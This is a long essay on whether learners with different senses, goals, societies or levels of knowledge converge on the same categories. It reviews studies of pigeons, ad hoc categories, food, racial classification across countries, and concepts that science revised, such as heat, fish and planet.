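Researchers have usually avoided the cases that would best test whether animals share human boundaries. Herrnstein and colleagues photographed no shrubs or bushes for their tree experiment, because these would have been ambiguous. In their water experiment, they left out visible drops of water, such as rain, and counted ice and snow as non-water unless the picture also showed liquid water. These choices made the training fair to the pigeons, but they also mean that the experiment can't show where a pigeon would stop treating something as a tree. The natural abstraction hypothesis requires learners to find approximately the same categories, so agreement on clear cases such as oaks isn't enough. Researchers could test for this by training pigeons on clear trees and clear non-trees, and then showing them shrubs, vines and saplings without rewarding either response.

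Shared ancestry also makes the agreement between pigeons and people less independent. Soto and Wasserman propose that all vertebrates may share core mechanisms for recognizing objects, to which primates have added abilities such as rule-based learning and specialized face processing. If they are right, people and pigeons may find the same photographs similar partly because they inherited the same visual mechanisms. Both also need to find food, avoid collisions and notice other animals. A pigeon's agreement with people is therefore weaker evidence than that of a learner with no vertebrate ancestors, but stronger than that of another human population.

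The animals had different brains from people, no language and sometimes different senses. But most were vertebrates like us and shared many of our needs, and human trainers chose most of the categories. Learners this different from people can find the same clusters among everyday things and detect the same simple shapes, but there is little evidence that they would draw the same category boundaries without a trainer.

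## Categories made for a purpose, such as things to save from a fire

A person can group the same things differently because her goal has changed, even if her senses and general knowledge have not. She would normally group her dog with other mammals, but if her house caught fire, she might group it with her children, her stereo and a blanket, as things to take outside.

When people consider the same goal, they can agree about the categories made for it roughly as well as they agree about fruit or furniture. Learners with different goals can therefore still understand one another's categories. But if they can remember only part of what they see, two learners with different needs may keep completely different information.

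### Categories that cut across kinds

Features tend to occur in bundles. An animal with feathers probably flies and builds nests, and probably has no gills. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) argued that people's categories of concrete things follow these bundles and so aren't arbitrary. They also argued that categories carry the most information at a "basic" level, such as "chair", which lies between "furniture" and "kitchen chair". Their view is close to Wentworth's claim that people's concepts are natural summaries of the world.

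In *Ad hoc categories*, Barsalou (1983) studied categories that cut across the bundles of features. Things to save from a fire include a dog and a stereo, which have few features in common, but exclude wolves and squirrels, which have many in common with a dog. He called such a category ad hoc if most people rarely think of it. A goal-derived category is any category that people form to achieve a goal. It may begin as ad hoc and become familiar with use, as "things to pack in a suitcase" does for someone who travels every week.

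In Barsalou's first experiment, twelve students read short stories about people with goals. In one story, Roy has double-crossed the Mafia and has to leave Las Vegas to stay alive. The students saw six things he might do, circled the ways to escape being killed, and ranked all six from the best example to the worst. Changing his identity and moving to the mountains of South America clearly belonged, while staying in Las Vegas clearly didn't. Barsalou also included doubtful items, such as moving to Reno.

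The students disagreed about most of the doubtful items. On a scale from 0 (an even split) to 1 (complete agreement), five of the eight doubtful items averaged .17, while the other items in the same sets averaged .96. But the students agreed about the rankings as closely in sets with doubtful items (.92) as in sets without them (.88). They agreed about which escapes were better, but not about how good an escape had to be to belong in the category. Similarly, speakers of different languages agreed about how similar containers were but put the boundaries between names in different places.

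Easy comparisons raise these agreement figures. For example, almost anyone can see that joining a card club is a better way to make friends than going to prison for murder. Among items that clearly belonged to a category, agreement about their order was only .54.

Barsalou then compared nine ad hoc categories with nine common ones, such as birds, fruit and tools. Twenty students each gave four examples of every category. Twelve other students rated how typical some of these examples were, and another twelve ranked them.

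| Measure | Common categories | Ad hoc categories |
|---|---|---|
| Different examples among the 80 that students gave | 20.3 | 37.0 |
| Students who gave the most popular example | 84% | 56% |
| Agreement between two students' typicality ratings | .50 | .56 |
| Agreement between two students' typicality rankings | .57 | .54 |

The students thought of more varied examples for the ad hoc categories, probably because they had little practice with them. But when they judged the same examples, they agreed about typicality as much as they did for common categories.

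This is limited evidence about goals, because only three of the nine ad hoc categories describe something a person might want: ways to make friends, ways to escape the Mafia, and plunder for conquerors. Others, such as things that float or things that have a smell, depend on properties that a learner could detect without having a particular goal. All the participants were psychology students, and people whose lives are less alike might agree on the goal but disagree about what serves it.

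### Ideals and averages

A typical member of a common category is often close to the category's average. A robin, for example, shares many features with other birds. In 1985 Barsalou compared three possible predictors of typicality: how close a member is to the average, how close it comes to an ideal that serves the category's goal, and how often people encounter it as a member of that category. All three predicted typicality in common categories, but only the last two did in goal-derived categories, such as things to save from a fire.

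Suppose a dieter has five snacks with 20, 60, 100, 140 and 180 calories. The average is 100, so a learner that looks for the average member would choose the 100-calorie snack as the most typical. The ideal diet food has no calories, so the dieter would choose the 20-calorie snack. If she finds three more 180-calorie snacks, the average rises to 130, but the 20-calorie snack is still the best example.

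The result for common categories suggests that people's needs influence those categories too. In a 2000 study, Elizabeth Lynch, John Coley and Douglas Medin asked tree experts to rate how good various trees were as examples of trees. The ratings depended on a tree's height and on whether it was "weedy", meaning a nuisance to people who look after trees, and not on how close it was to the average tree. The experts surely knew that a weedy tree is still a tree, so their ideal affected which trees they considered good examples, but not necessarily which things they counted as trees. Two learners could therefore agree on which things are trees and still choose very different ones to explain the concept.

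### Foods sorted by kind and by meal

Most people use more than one system of categories, even for familiar things like food. *Food for thought* (Ross and Murphy, 1999) found in seven studies that people group foods both by kind, such as meats and vegetables, and by the situation in which they eat them, such as breakfast foods and snacks. A bagel, for instance, is both a grain product and a breakfast food. *A probabilistic model of cross-categorization* (Shafto, Kemp and colleagues, 2011) reports that when participants saw the name of a food and listed categories for it, about 50 percent of their answers were kinds and 42 percent were situations.

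Ross and Murphy's participants sorted foods mainly by kind, though situations also had some influence. Categories such as breakfast foods came to mind less readily than kinds did, but more readily than new ad hoc categories. This fits Barsalou's suggestion that categories made for a purpose can become established through repeated use.

Each system is useful for different inferences. In an example from Shafto and colleagues, steak is high in iron because it is meat, but people often serve it with wine because it is a dinner food. A person who plans a week of meals needs both systems, one to estimate nutrients such as iron and the other to decide which foods suit which meal.

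Nguyen and Murphy (2003), in *An Apple is More Than Just a Fruit*, found that three-year-olds could group foods either by kind or by meal, and that four-year-olds could put the same food into both sorts of category. By age seven, children used a food's kind to infer what it contains and its meal to infer when people eat it.

A category such as breakfast food depends on convention as well as need. Everyone who eats breakfast wants something suitable for the morning, but grilled fish is a common breakfast in Japan and an unusual one in the United States. Food may also be a special case. *To Be or Not to Be* (2026), which tested how transformations affect category membership, found that people judged foods differently from other things and cautions that no single strategy covers both.

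But people use several systems for animals too. Shafto and colleagues cite a 1994 experiment in which Evan Heit and Joshua Rubinstein asked people to make inferences about unfamiliar properties. For anatomy, such as a liver with two chambers, people relied on an animal's biological kind. For behavior, such as traveling in a zigzag, they relied more on how and where it lives. So people would group whales with bears when reasoning about anatomy and with tuna when reasoning about behavior.

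### One person's concepts

If a person groups whales with bears at one time and with tuna at another, she has no single way of grouping animals for another learner to converge on. The learner can still converge on the set of groupings she can use, which is a more reasonable target.

Some of these groupings may be more basic than others. In 1997 Medin and colleagues asked several kinds of tree expert to sort trees. Landscape workers sorted them by their use in landscaping, but didn't rely on those groups when judging which trees would share a biological property. The genus, such as oak or maple, was especially important in the experts' reasoning. This supports the natural abstraction hypothesis, because even experts who preferred to sort by purpose had another system that followed biology more closely. But a question about biology favors biological groups, just as a question about what to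 plant on a narrow street would favor groups based on landscaping use.

Goals don't explain all the variation in how one person categorizes things. *Natural categories* (1978) describes an experiment in which thirty students decided whether each of 540 items belonged to a category, then repeated the task in another session. They were consistent about clear cases, such as whether a chair is furniture. For borderline items, such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often changed their own answers. The task was the same both times, so some apparent differences between people may be ordinary inconsistency, as with the bilingual children's variable naming.

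A word can also have different standards in different settings. Hampton (2024), in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, suggests that concepts develop under pressure from the physical and social world, language and conversation, and personal experience. A term may have a precise definition in law or science and a looser one in everyday speech. For example, lawyers need a definition of "vehicle" that determines whether an electric scooter may use the road. A parent who tells a child to watch out for vehicles needs no such definition, though both have much the same machines in mind.

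### Four possessions and one bit of memory

A small example shows when different needs can keep learners from sharing a category. Consider four possessions:

| | Hard to replace | Easy to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to carry | Passport | Paperback |
| Hard to carry | Heirloom piano | Wardrobe |

Erin and Frank can each store only one bit about each possession, the answer to a yes-or-no question. Erin may have to leave the house quickly, so she records whether she can carry it. Frank is choosing what to protect from damage, so he records whether he can replace it. Erin groups the passport with the paperback because she can carry both, while Frank groups it with the piano because he can't replace either.

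The mutual information between the two learners' answers, which is the number of bits one answer provides about the other, is zero here. Of the two possessions Erin can carry, Frank can replace one but not the other, and the same is true of the two she can't carry. Each combination of answers therefore has probability 1/4, the product of the separate probabilities, 1/2 × 1/2. Neither learner can translate the other's category into its own terms, although both examined the same objects.

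With two bits each, Erin and Frank can record both answers. Each can then reconstruct the other's groups perfectly, even though their needs still differ.

The size of the problem also depends on whether the features are correlated. Suppose half the possessions in Erin and Frank's house are easy to carry, 90 percent of those are easy to replace, and 90 percent of the rest are hard to replace. Erin's one-bit answer now provides about 0.53 bits of information about Frank's, and lets her guess his correctly nine times out of ten. If the two features always matched, Erin and Frank would make the same groups for different reasons. Different interests therefore matter less for cats and dogs, which differ in many correlated features, than for possessions in a burning house.

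Learners with different needs therefore form the most different categories when memory is limited and the relevant features are independent. More memory makes agreement possible but doesn't guarantee it. Erin might use her second bit to record which of the portable things are lightest, and still not know which things Frank can replace. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* likewise pointed out that a learner's values affect which parts of a large summary it keeps.

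### Whether goals only select features

Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis can reply that Erin's and Frank's goals only led them to pay attention to different features of the world, such as weight and scarcity, which neither of them invented. Barsalou's experiment supports this reply, because his students could form Roy's category from a short description of Roy's goal, without sharing that goal. Convergence requires only that concepts can be translated, so a category that another learner can reconstruct from a description of its purpose is not much of an obstacle.

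Shafto and colleagues offer further support with a computer program called CrossCat, which can find several systems of categories without having a goal. It starts with a table that shows which objects have which features. It then divides the features into sets and uses each set to sort all the objects separately. The program prefers arrangements with a high value of

p(s) × p(w) × p(D | s, w)

Here D is the table, s is the division of the features into sets, and w is the resulting categories. The first two terms favor few sets and few categories, while the third favors categories whose members have the same features. Given a table of animals, CrossCat produced one system with groups such as mammals and birds, and another based on whether animals live on land, in the sea or in the air. It grouped bats with dolphins in the first system and with eagles in the second.

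CrossCat also predicted human sorting better than several rival models. Thirty people sorted cards showing invented bugs, then looked for other ways to sort them until they found no more. But the experimenters had told them that foods can be sorted by kind or by meal, so the result doesn't show that people would have looked for a second way to sort the cards without a hint.

Two learners could see the same features, have no conflicting goals, and still disagree about whether to add a second system. For one table of eight objects and six features, CrossCat's best arrangement had two systems and was nearly twice as probable as a simpler arrangement with one. The program has a setting that controls how readily it adds systems and categories. If we halve this setting, the simpler arrangement becomes about two and a half times as probable as the other.

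The features in the table also came from people. One feature in the animal example was whether an animal is dangerous, which depends on who might meet it, so a mouse and an elephant would need different tables. The value of an heirloom likewise depends on the family's history, and a stranger couldn't discover it by examining the piano. Goals may select among existing features, but some of those features are relations between an object and a particular learner.

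A more serious difficulty is predicting which concepts learners will use, which the natural abstraction hypothesis is supposed to do. Twenty possessions can form 2^20 groups, more than a million, and with enough ingenuity we could invent a purpose for almost any of them. If all these groups qualify as natural concepts, the hypothesis rules out almost nothing. If only features such as weight qualify, it makes a more useful prediction, but about the features used to build categories rather than the categories themselves. The semantic primes had the same limitation, since people could share basic meanings and still build different concepts from them.

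The best answer to this difficulty may be that capable learners have many goals. Suppose animals have ten yes-or-no features, nine of which always go together, while the tenth, tameness, is independent of the rest. A learner with one bit of memory that records an animal's kind will get the first nine features right and guess the tenth correctly half the time, for an average of 9.5 out of 10. If it records tameness instead, it will average only 5.5. A learner should therefore record the kind if it might need any of the features, whatever its current goal, and record tameness if that is all it will ever need to know. On this view, generalists should converge more than specialists, at least where many features go together.

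People are generalists, which may be why their ordinary categories are more stable than their lists of things to save from a fire. Language models can also answer questions on many subjects, but a model that lists sensible things to save may just have learned people's priorities from human text. Comparing networks trained separately on different objectives is a better way to find out how much a learner's goal affects its concepts.

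The goal varied in these comparisons, but the objects and the participants' human senses and culture stayed largely the same. Learners can often reconstruct one another's goal-derived categories from features they both detect. However, learners with little memory and different, narrow needs may share no categories where those features are independent.

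## Race and other social categories in different societies

A child with one Black parent and one white parent often counts as Black in the United States. In Brazil, people may call the same child white, brown or Black, depending mostly on how the child looks. The two countries assign people to racial categories by different rules.

Claims that race is universal, or that it is a social construct, often combine three separate questions: whether people everywhere sort others into groups, where they draw the lines, and whether they believe that members of a group share a hidden inner nature, which psychologists call essentialism. *Childhood essentialism* (2025), a review of the research, applies the term to categories as different as tigers, boys and gold. The three questions can have different answers. Football fans, for example, divide themselves sharply into rival groups, but few think the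 other side's supporters were born that way.

The readiness to form groups does seem to be universal. Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides (2001), in *Can race be erased*, note that people in all known cultures appear to favor their own group. Even trivial groupings can produce this favoritism. In 1971 Henri Tajfel and colleagues divided English schoolboys into groups on grounds such as which of two painters they supposedly preferred, and the boys still gave more money to members of their own group.

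But this readiness doesn't determine which groups people form. Sex, age and kinship matter in every society, though the words for relatives vary. Race can't have mattered for nearly as long as they have. Kurzban and colleagues point out that our hunter-gatherer ancestors traveled on foot and rarely moved more than 40 miles, so they would almost never have met anyone from a distant population.

### Ancestry and appearance in Brazil and the United States

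*To Be or Not to Be (Black or Multiracial or White)* (Chen, de Paula Couto et al., 2017) compared how Brazilians and Americans classify people by race. In one experiment, participants saw pictures of multiracial children and read that a child's parents were both Black, both white, or one of each. This information affected the Americans' answers but not those of the Brazilians, who went by the child's looks.

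In another experiment, participants classified portraits that varied in skin tone and facial features. Even with only appearance to judge by, Brazilians relied more on skin tone and Americans relied more on facial features.

These rules produce categories that cut across each other. Suppose one of two full sisters has light skin and the other dark. A rule based on ancestry puts them in the same category, while a rule based on skin tone separates them and groups each with people she isn't related to. Neither system is a finer version of the other, just as neither English nor Chinese makes finer distinctions among chairs and sofas.

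History helps explain the difference. According to *Black, white or multicultural* (2017), the University of Utah's summary of the study, the United States used formal rules to deny rights to African Americans, while Brazil encouraged marriage between races. American officials enforcing these rules had to decide who counted as Black, and the "one-drop rule" included anyone with any Black ancestry. By contrast, *Context-dependence of race self-classification* reports that every Brazilian census since the first, in 1872, has included a mixed-race category.

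Racial boundaries can also move within a few decades. Brazil introduced racial quotas in the early 2000s, which gave people a reason to identify as non-white. *The changing relationship between racial identity and skin color in Brazil* reports that some scholars now see Brazil becoming more conscious of race and more divided into two groups, while the United States becomes more multiracial and fluid. Brazilians' ancestry can't have changed enough in that time to explain the shift.

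Motives can also affect how people classify others by race. In a third experiment, Chen and colleagues had participants read about either the social advantages of white people or a social change that favored Black people. Americans who generally supported social hierarchies classified more faces as Black when they felt that the existing order was under threat, but Brazilians with similar views did not. The racial boundary was therefore partly need-driven for some Americans, because it served a purpose for them.

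Americans also disagree among themselves. *How People Perceive Multiracial Faces Isn't Always So Black and White* (Vahaba, 2023) describes research in which white children and adults more often saw multiracial faces as Black, while Black children and adults more often saw them as white. Unlike objects, people can claim to belong to a category, and others can reject the claim. *Policing the Boundaries of Blackness* (Thompson, Trejo and colleagues, 2026) examines how Black and white Americans decide whose claims to be Black they accept.

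### The same faces in Japan, Sweden and the United States

In *What is socially constructed about race*, Osanami Törngren, Nyström and Moriuchi (2026) showed students in three countries 24 photographs of faces from an American database. The people in the photographs had stated their own race. The students could classify each face as Asian, Black, Latinx, Middle Eastern, mixed or white. The table shows how often their choice matched the person's own description.

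| Students | Asian faces | Black faces | Latino faces | White faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan (22) | 87% | 55% | 33% | 96% |
| Sweden (37) | 93% | 78% | 47% | 97% |
| United States (21) | 92% | 81% | 52% | 93% |

The mistakes seem to reflect the minorities that students knew from home. Japanese students classified 22.5 percent of the Black faces as Latinx, and Brazilians are one of Japan's larger minorities. Swedish students often took Latino faces for Middle Eastern ones, and many immigrants to Sweden come from Syria and Iraq. (The exact figures for Latino faces need caution, since three of the Swedish percentages add up to 105.)

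The researchers had left out faces that Americans considered atypical of their race, much as the pigeon experiments left out shrubs, so the close agreement about Asian and white faces may not mean that some racial boundaries are the same everywhere. Of the faces they kept, Americans had rated the white ones as the most typical and the Latino ones as the least. The students also had to choose from the researchers' list, so the study can't show which categories Japanese or Swedish students would have used on their own.

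Osanami Törngren and colleagues also tracked the students' eye movements. In each country, the time students spent looking at the eyes, nose and mouth did not vary significantly with the race of the face. Students in different countries spent different amounts of time looking at the nose, but they did so for faces of every race, so this can't easily explain why they disagreed about Black faces and agreed about white ones. They probably saw much the same features but had learned to draw different conclusions from them.

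### Babies raised by another group

Researchers often test whether people think group membership comes from a hidden nature by telling them a story about a baby born to one couple and raised by another. The story separates birth from upbringing, which usually go together, and it can reveal beliefs that people don't state openly. Bloch, Solomon and Carey (2001), in *Zafimaniry*, used such a story in a remote village in eastern Madagascar, whose people profess ideas about inheritance that differ from Western ones. They asked adults and children aged 7 to 16 whether the baby would grow up to resemble his birth parents or his adoptive parents in body, beliefs, preferences, temperament and skills.

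Astuti, Solomon and Carey (2004), in *Constraints on conceptual development*, extended the method to group membership among the Vezo, who fish on Madagascar's west coast. Anthropologists had reported that the Vezo consider people Vezo because of what they do, such as fishing and sailing, not who their parents are. The adults' answers supported this. They expected an adopted baby to inherit bodily traits from the birth parents, as Americans do, but to belong to the group that raised it. Vezo children, however, tended to think that birth decides a person's group.

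This is surprising if children simply absorb what adults believe. Astuti and colleagues conclude that constraints within the child shape early ideas about groups, and that Vezo children later overturn them. In an earlier lecture, *Are we all natural dualists* (2000), Astuti suggested that the children can't yet grasp how adults classify people because they don't separate the effects of birth from those of upbringing. This would explain their answers without an inborn belief in group essences, since a child who doesn't separate the two might well choose the birth parents for everything.

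Francisco Gil-White used a similar story in western Mongolia, where Mongols and Kazakhs live near each other. He described a baby from one group who grows up with the other, learns its customs and never hears about the birth parents. Most of the adults he asked said the child would still belong to the birth parents' group. Vezo adults gave the opposite answer to much the same question.

These answers show that many people in Mongolia define their groups by descent, but people can do this without believing that a group's members share a hidden nature. For example, someone who inherits a title of nobility keeps it even if farmers raise him, whether or not anyone believes in noble blood. It would be better evidence of essentialism if people expected the child to develop the birth group's habits or character without ever meeting its members.

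### How beliefs about race develop

Comparisons of children in different communities also suggest that essentialism about race depends on where people grow up. In a study published in 2009, Marjorie Rhodes and Susan Gelman asked 435 participants aged 5 to 18 whether a visitor from a faraway place could be right to treat two different things as the same kind. The participants came from two American communities, one rural and conservative, the other urban and more liberal. Even the youngest children thought that other people could be wrong about which animals are the same kind, but they more readily accepted unusual groupings of objects such as furniture.

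Young children in both the conservative and the liberal American communities also accepted other ways of grouping people by race. Older participants in the conservative community were more likely than the young children to treat racial groups as facts of nature, while those in the liberal community remained more flexible. Among the Vezo, by contrast, essentialism about groups fell with age.

The categories that children treat as natural also vary between countries. In 2013, Gil Diesendruck and colleagues compared 109 children aged 5 and 10 in the United States and Israel. Children in both countries thought there was only one correct way to divide people by gender, but that other societies could reasonably group occupations differently. Their views of race and ethnicity depended on the country. We would expect this if children are ready to believe that some social groups are natural but learn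 which ones from their society.

### Species, alliances and ways of talking

Gil-White proposed one of at least three competing explanations in *Are Ethnic Groups Biological “Species” to the Human Brain* (2001). He argued that people have a mental system for reasoning about plant and animal species, and that ethnic groups trigger it because they resemble species in that their members tend to marry one another and children belong to the same group as their parents. A person who uses this system for an ethnic group will expect its members to share an inner nature, as tigers do, even though ethnic groups have none.

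This account explains why people rarely essentialize groups such as dentists, who come from many families and marry whom they like. It fits the Vezo adults less well, since they use descent to explain bodily traits but not group membership.

Kurzban and colleagues proposed instead that the mind tracks alliances, meaning who cooperates with whom and who will side with whom in a conflict. Alliances are often invisible until a dispute breaks out, so people benefit from noticing any accent, clothing or physical feature that predicts them. In a segregated society, skin color can be one of those predictors. On this account, the brain has no special system for race, and people would pay less attention to race if it stopped predicting alliances.

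The remaining explanation is that children learn essentialism from language, especially from generic statements, which describe a whole kind ("boys like trucks") rather than an individual ("this boy likes trucks"). In 2012 Rhodes, Sarah-Jane Leslie and Christina Tworek tested this with an invented group called Zarpies, whose members varied in race, sex and age. Four-year-olds and adults who heard statements about "Zarpies" were more likely than those who heard about "this Zarpie" to think that Zarpies share an inherited nature. Parents also made more generic statements about Zarpies when the researchers had led them to believe the group has an essence, so parents could pass the belief to their children without stating it.

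Alexander Noyes and Frank Keil argued in 2019 that generic statements mainly teach people that a group is a useful basis for predictions. Listeners don't have to conclude that biology explains why. For example, "Brazilians speak Portuguese" supports many good predictions, but few people who hear it think Brazilians speak Portuguese because of their biology.

These explanations can all be partly right. Moya and colleagues (2015) used switched-at-birth stories in Peru, Fiji and the United States to compare reasoning about species, reasoning that evolved for social life, and general learning, and concluded that people use all three. In every country, people came to expect bodily traits to depend more on birth and beliefs to depend more on upbringing. But only the Americans expected parents to have much influence over how their children turn out, so ideas about upbringing also vary with culture.

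### An argument between basketball teams

Kurzban and colleagues tested a prediction of the alliance account. They showed students photographs of eight young men, four Black and four white, each paired with statements from a heated argument between two basketball teams. Each team had two Black players and two white ones, so race didn't predict which team a man was on. After a short distraction, the students had to match 24 statements to the men who had made them.

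The test uses students' mistakes to infer how they grouped the men. A student who has mentally grouped them by race will more often confuse one Black player with another than with a white player, while one who has grouped them by team will more often confuse teammates. For any statement, the seven wrong answers include one teammate of the same race as the speaker and two men of each other combination of race and team, so the researchers halved the counts of the other errors so that random guessing would not favor any type of error. They then calculated how strongly the students grouped the men, on a scale from 0 (no grouping) to 1 (the maximum).

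When all the men wore the same color, the students grouped them by race (.67) more than by team (.31). When each team wore its own color, grouping by team rose to .79 and grouping by race fell to .49. In a repeat with new photographs, grouping by race fell from .57 to .15. In a version with men and women instead of Black and white men, grouping by sex fell only from .91 to .84. Each condition had 51 to 57 students.

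Later replication attempts found a smaller effect. Voorspoels, Bartlema and Vanpaemel (2014), in *Can race really be erased*, repeated the experiment online with 463 Americans after publicly registering their analysis plan. Grouping by race fell again when the teams wore different colors, but the effect size was .09, compared with .18 and .28 in the original experiments. They also report that David Johnson and Joseph Cesario had found a similar trend, but it was too weak to count as a replication.

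The design has a more basic flaw, which went unnoticed for almost twenty years. In *The correct way to test the hypothesis that racial categorization is a byproduct of alliance tracking* (2021), David Pietraszewski pointed out that race failed to predict teams in both of the original conditions, which differed only in the shirts. To test the alliance account, researchers needed to compare people who knew about the teams with people who didn't. He also noted that the correction for guessing had biased the original effect sizes.

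Pietraszewski therefore added a condition with the same faces and shirt colors, but with statements that gave no hint of teams. His 396 students, between 37 and 41 in each condition, grouped the people as follows:

| What the students saw | Grouping by race | Grouping by sex |
|---|---|---|
| An argument without teams | .75 | .80 |
| Soccer teams | .53 | .82 |
| Basketball teams | .49 | .71 |
| Basketball teams, with shirts visible during the memory test | −.07 | .62 |

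Grouping by race fell in all three conditions with teams, and it fell more than grouping by sex did. The shirts alone can't explain this, because students ignored shirts that didn't stand for teams. The last row is the most striking but the least reliable, because students could see the shirts during the test and so could match a statement to a team without remembering who had said it. In the two rows above it, which are better evidence, grouping by race fell substantially but did not disappear.

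The effect doesn't depend on conflict either. In *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin*, Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby (2014) found that peaceful cooperation across racial lines also reduced grouping by race, but had no effect on grouping by sex.

These experiments support the view that people notice race partly because it predicts social relationships. They are weaker evidence that this is the only reason, because participants usually still grouped people by race to some extent. The participants in the original experiments and in Pietraszewski's 2021 study were also students at one Californian university. Running the experiment in Brazil would be a good further test, because race there has been less closely tied to political attitudes and a sense of belonging to a group. If the alliance account is right, Brazilians should group strangers less by race from the start.

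The memory test also measures only which of their categories people use in a given situation. A student who confused teammates of different races could still have said which players were Black. She could group the players in several ways and used the one that suited the situation.

### Categories that people make predictive

Ancestry leaves real traces in people's DNA and appearance, which an artificial learner could also detect, but those traces don't determine where the boundaries between races fall. Kurzban and colleagues note that most human genetic variation lies within populations, and that the differences between populations are at most gradual. Under the one-drop rule, a person with one Black great-grandparent and seven white ones counted as Black. A learner that sorted people by overall genetic similarity would have no basis for drawing the line there.

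A learner that had to predict how people live would have a reason to adopt their social categories. In a hypothetical town, loan applicants are split evenly between two ancestry groups. The bank approves 80 percent of applications from one group and 40 percent from the other. Skin tone matches ancestry for 70 percent of the people in each group. A newcomer who uses skin tone to predict the bank's decisions will expect approval rates of .7 × 80 + .3 × 40 = 68 percent for one tone and .7 × 40 + .3 × 80 = 52 percent for the other. That gap is only 16 percentage points, compared with 40 between the ancestry groups, so the newcomer will predict better by adopting the town's boundary, even if it seems arbitrary.

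Discrimination can affect where people live, what they earn and whom they marry, so each of these becomes a clue to their race. An artificial learner could then discover racial categories from such records without seeing a racial label. Social convention has made these traits cluster, much as nature makes an animal's features occur together. Several learners finding the same cluster therefore doesn't show whether nature or society produced it.

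Two learners may represent a racial group differently and still make equally good predictions until circumstances change. One might represent the group as "people whom this society classifies and treats in a certain way", and the other as "people who share a hidden nature that explains how they live". If a bank stops considering ancestry in its lending decisions, the first learner will expect the gap in approvals between groups to shrink, though perhaps slowly, because past refusals have left one group with less wealth. The second will expect the gap to remain. If a light-skinned woman with a Black parent moves from the United States to Brazil, the first learner will expect people there to assign her a different race, while the second will think they have made a mistake.

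Money works in a similar way. A learner that couldn't tell banknotes from other printed paper would fail to understand any modern economy, but it would also be mistaken to look for their value in the paper. Race is harder to study than money because people respond to how they are classified, which the philosopher Ian Hacking called a looping effect. Brazil's quotas may have changed who belonged to the categories "Black" and "brown" by giving people a reason to identify with them.

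For the natural abstraction hypothesis, this means that two learners in the same society can converge on a racial category that a learner in another society would have no use for. Islanders who have never seen snow likewise have little use for a category of snow, but a racial category is useful because of social conditions that people created.

The participants in these comparisons came from different societies and sometimes differed in age, but they all had human senses and a readiness to form groups. Learners from different societies can therefore draw different boundaries between the same people. However, any learner that has to predict how a society treats its members will need to represent that society's boundaries, though it doesn't have to believe they are natural.

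## Everyday concepts that science revised, such as heat, fish and planet

The history of science lets us compare learners who have the same kind of brain and face the same phenomena but differ in how much they know. Water boils as it did in the seventeenth century, for example, but people who study it now use concepts that nobody had then. If people gave up some of their categories as they learned more, a machine that knows more than we do might give up others. But modern scientists can usually work out what their predecessors were talking about, which suggests that the old concepts didn't disappear completely.

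### Heat and temperature

The psychologists Marianne Wiser and Susan Carey studied the records of the Accademia del Cimento, a group of experimenters who worked in Florence from 1657 to 1667. In "When Heat and Temperature Were One" (1983), they argued that the Florentines had good thermometers but did not distinguish heat from temperature. Their single concept of "heat" was roughly a strength of hotness, which a source such as a fire imposed on whatever was near it. Ice could impose cold in the same way.

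We now distinguish temperature, which is how hot something is, from heat, the energy that passes from a hotter thing to a colder one. A cup of boiling water has a higher temperature than a warm bath, but the bath gives off far more heat as it cools.

Joseph Black, a Scottish chemist, drew this distinction around 1760. *After chemistry and electricity, heat* describes how an earlier experiment by Daniel Gabriel Fahrenheit, in which water and mercury had different heating effects, led Black to specific heat. This is the heat needed to raise a given weight of a substance by one degree. If two liquids have masses m1 and m2, specific heats c1 and c2, and starting temperatures T1 and T2, their mixture will reach the temperature

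T = (m1c1T1 + m2c2T2) / (m1c1 + m2c2)

Suppose we pour a kilogram of mercury at 80°C into a kilogram of water at 20°C. A person with only a concept of hotness might expect the mixture to reach 50°C. But mercury's specific heat is about a thirtieth of water's, so the mixture would reach only about 22°C.

Black also discovered latent heat, which a substance absorbs or releases without changing temperature. Melting ice stays at 0°C while it absorbs enough heat to warm the same weight of water by about 80 degrees. Steam releases latent heat when it condenses. Scientific American's *The Measurement of Heat with the Thermometer* gives the example of a pound of steam, which holds enough heat to bring five and a half pounds of water to the steam's temperature. Someone who equated heat with a thermometer reading would not predict either effect.

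The Florentines' single concept of heat and temperature was still useful, because hotter things usually give off more heat. In a letter thanking Carey for the paper, McCarthy (1983), one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote that all concepts outside mathematics are probably confused to some extent. He thought that intelligent programs would also have to use confused concepts and correct them when they discovered the confusion. If he was right, two learners could disagree simply because one had corrected a concept before the other.

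### Whales and fish

In 1818 a New York court had to decide whether whale oil was fish oil. State law required the inspection of fish oil, and the merchant Samuel Judd, who had barrels of whale oil, refused to pay the inspector, James Maurice. The naturalist Samuel Mitchill testified that whales are mammals, as Carl Linnaeus had classified them sixty years earlier. The jury sided with the inspector. But the jurors also had to consider what the legislature meant by "fish oil", so they could have accepted everything Mitchill said about anatomy and still reached the same verdict.

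Someone who knows that a whale is a mammal can predict that it breathes air, has warm blood and nurses its young. Classifying it as a fish leads to wrong predictions about all three, though it gives correct ones about the whale's shape and where to find it.

Many biologists later stopped recognizing fish as a formal group, because they accept only groups that contain an ancestor and all its descendants. A lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a trout, so any such group that includes both the lungfish and the trout must also include cows and people. Biologists using this classification would predict that a newly studied lungfish gene will usually resemble the cow's version more than the trout's, whereas the everyday concept of a fish suggests the opposite.

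A category can also fail when features that used to go together turn up separately. Tweney (2006), discussing a book on conceptual change, describes how seventeenth-century taxonomists divided birds into two classes. Water birds had webbed feet and rounded beaks, while land birds had clawed feet and pointed beaks. The screamer, a South American bird with a pointed beak and partly webbed feet, fits neither class. The taxonomists based their division on the birds they knew, and a learner who had met different birds might never have made it.

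The everyday concept of a fish remains useful to anyone who wants to know how an animal moves or how to catch it. *Natural Kinds* (Khalidi, 2024) describes pluralism, the view that the world contains many real groupings, perhaps more than human categories can capture. People in different communities and periods could then pick out different groupings without being wrong. Pluralism fits the "useful" version of the natural abstraction hypothesis better than the "unique" one.

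### What astronomers voted on

The ancient Greeks counted seven planets, or "wanderers", because seven bright bodies moved against the stars. These included the Sun and the Moon but not the Earth. After Copernicus, astronomers came to use the word for bodies that orbit the Sun, so the Earth became a planet and the Sun and Moon were no longer counted as planets.

In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted to define a planet in the solar system as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough gravity to make itself nearly round, and has cleared the neighborhood of its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition because it shares its region with many other icy bodies.

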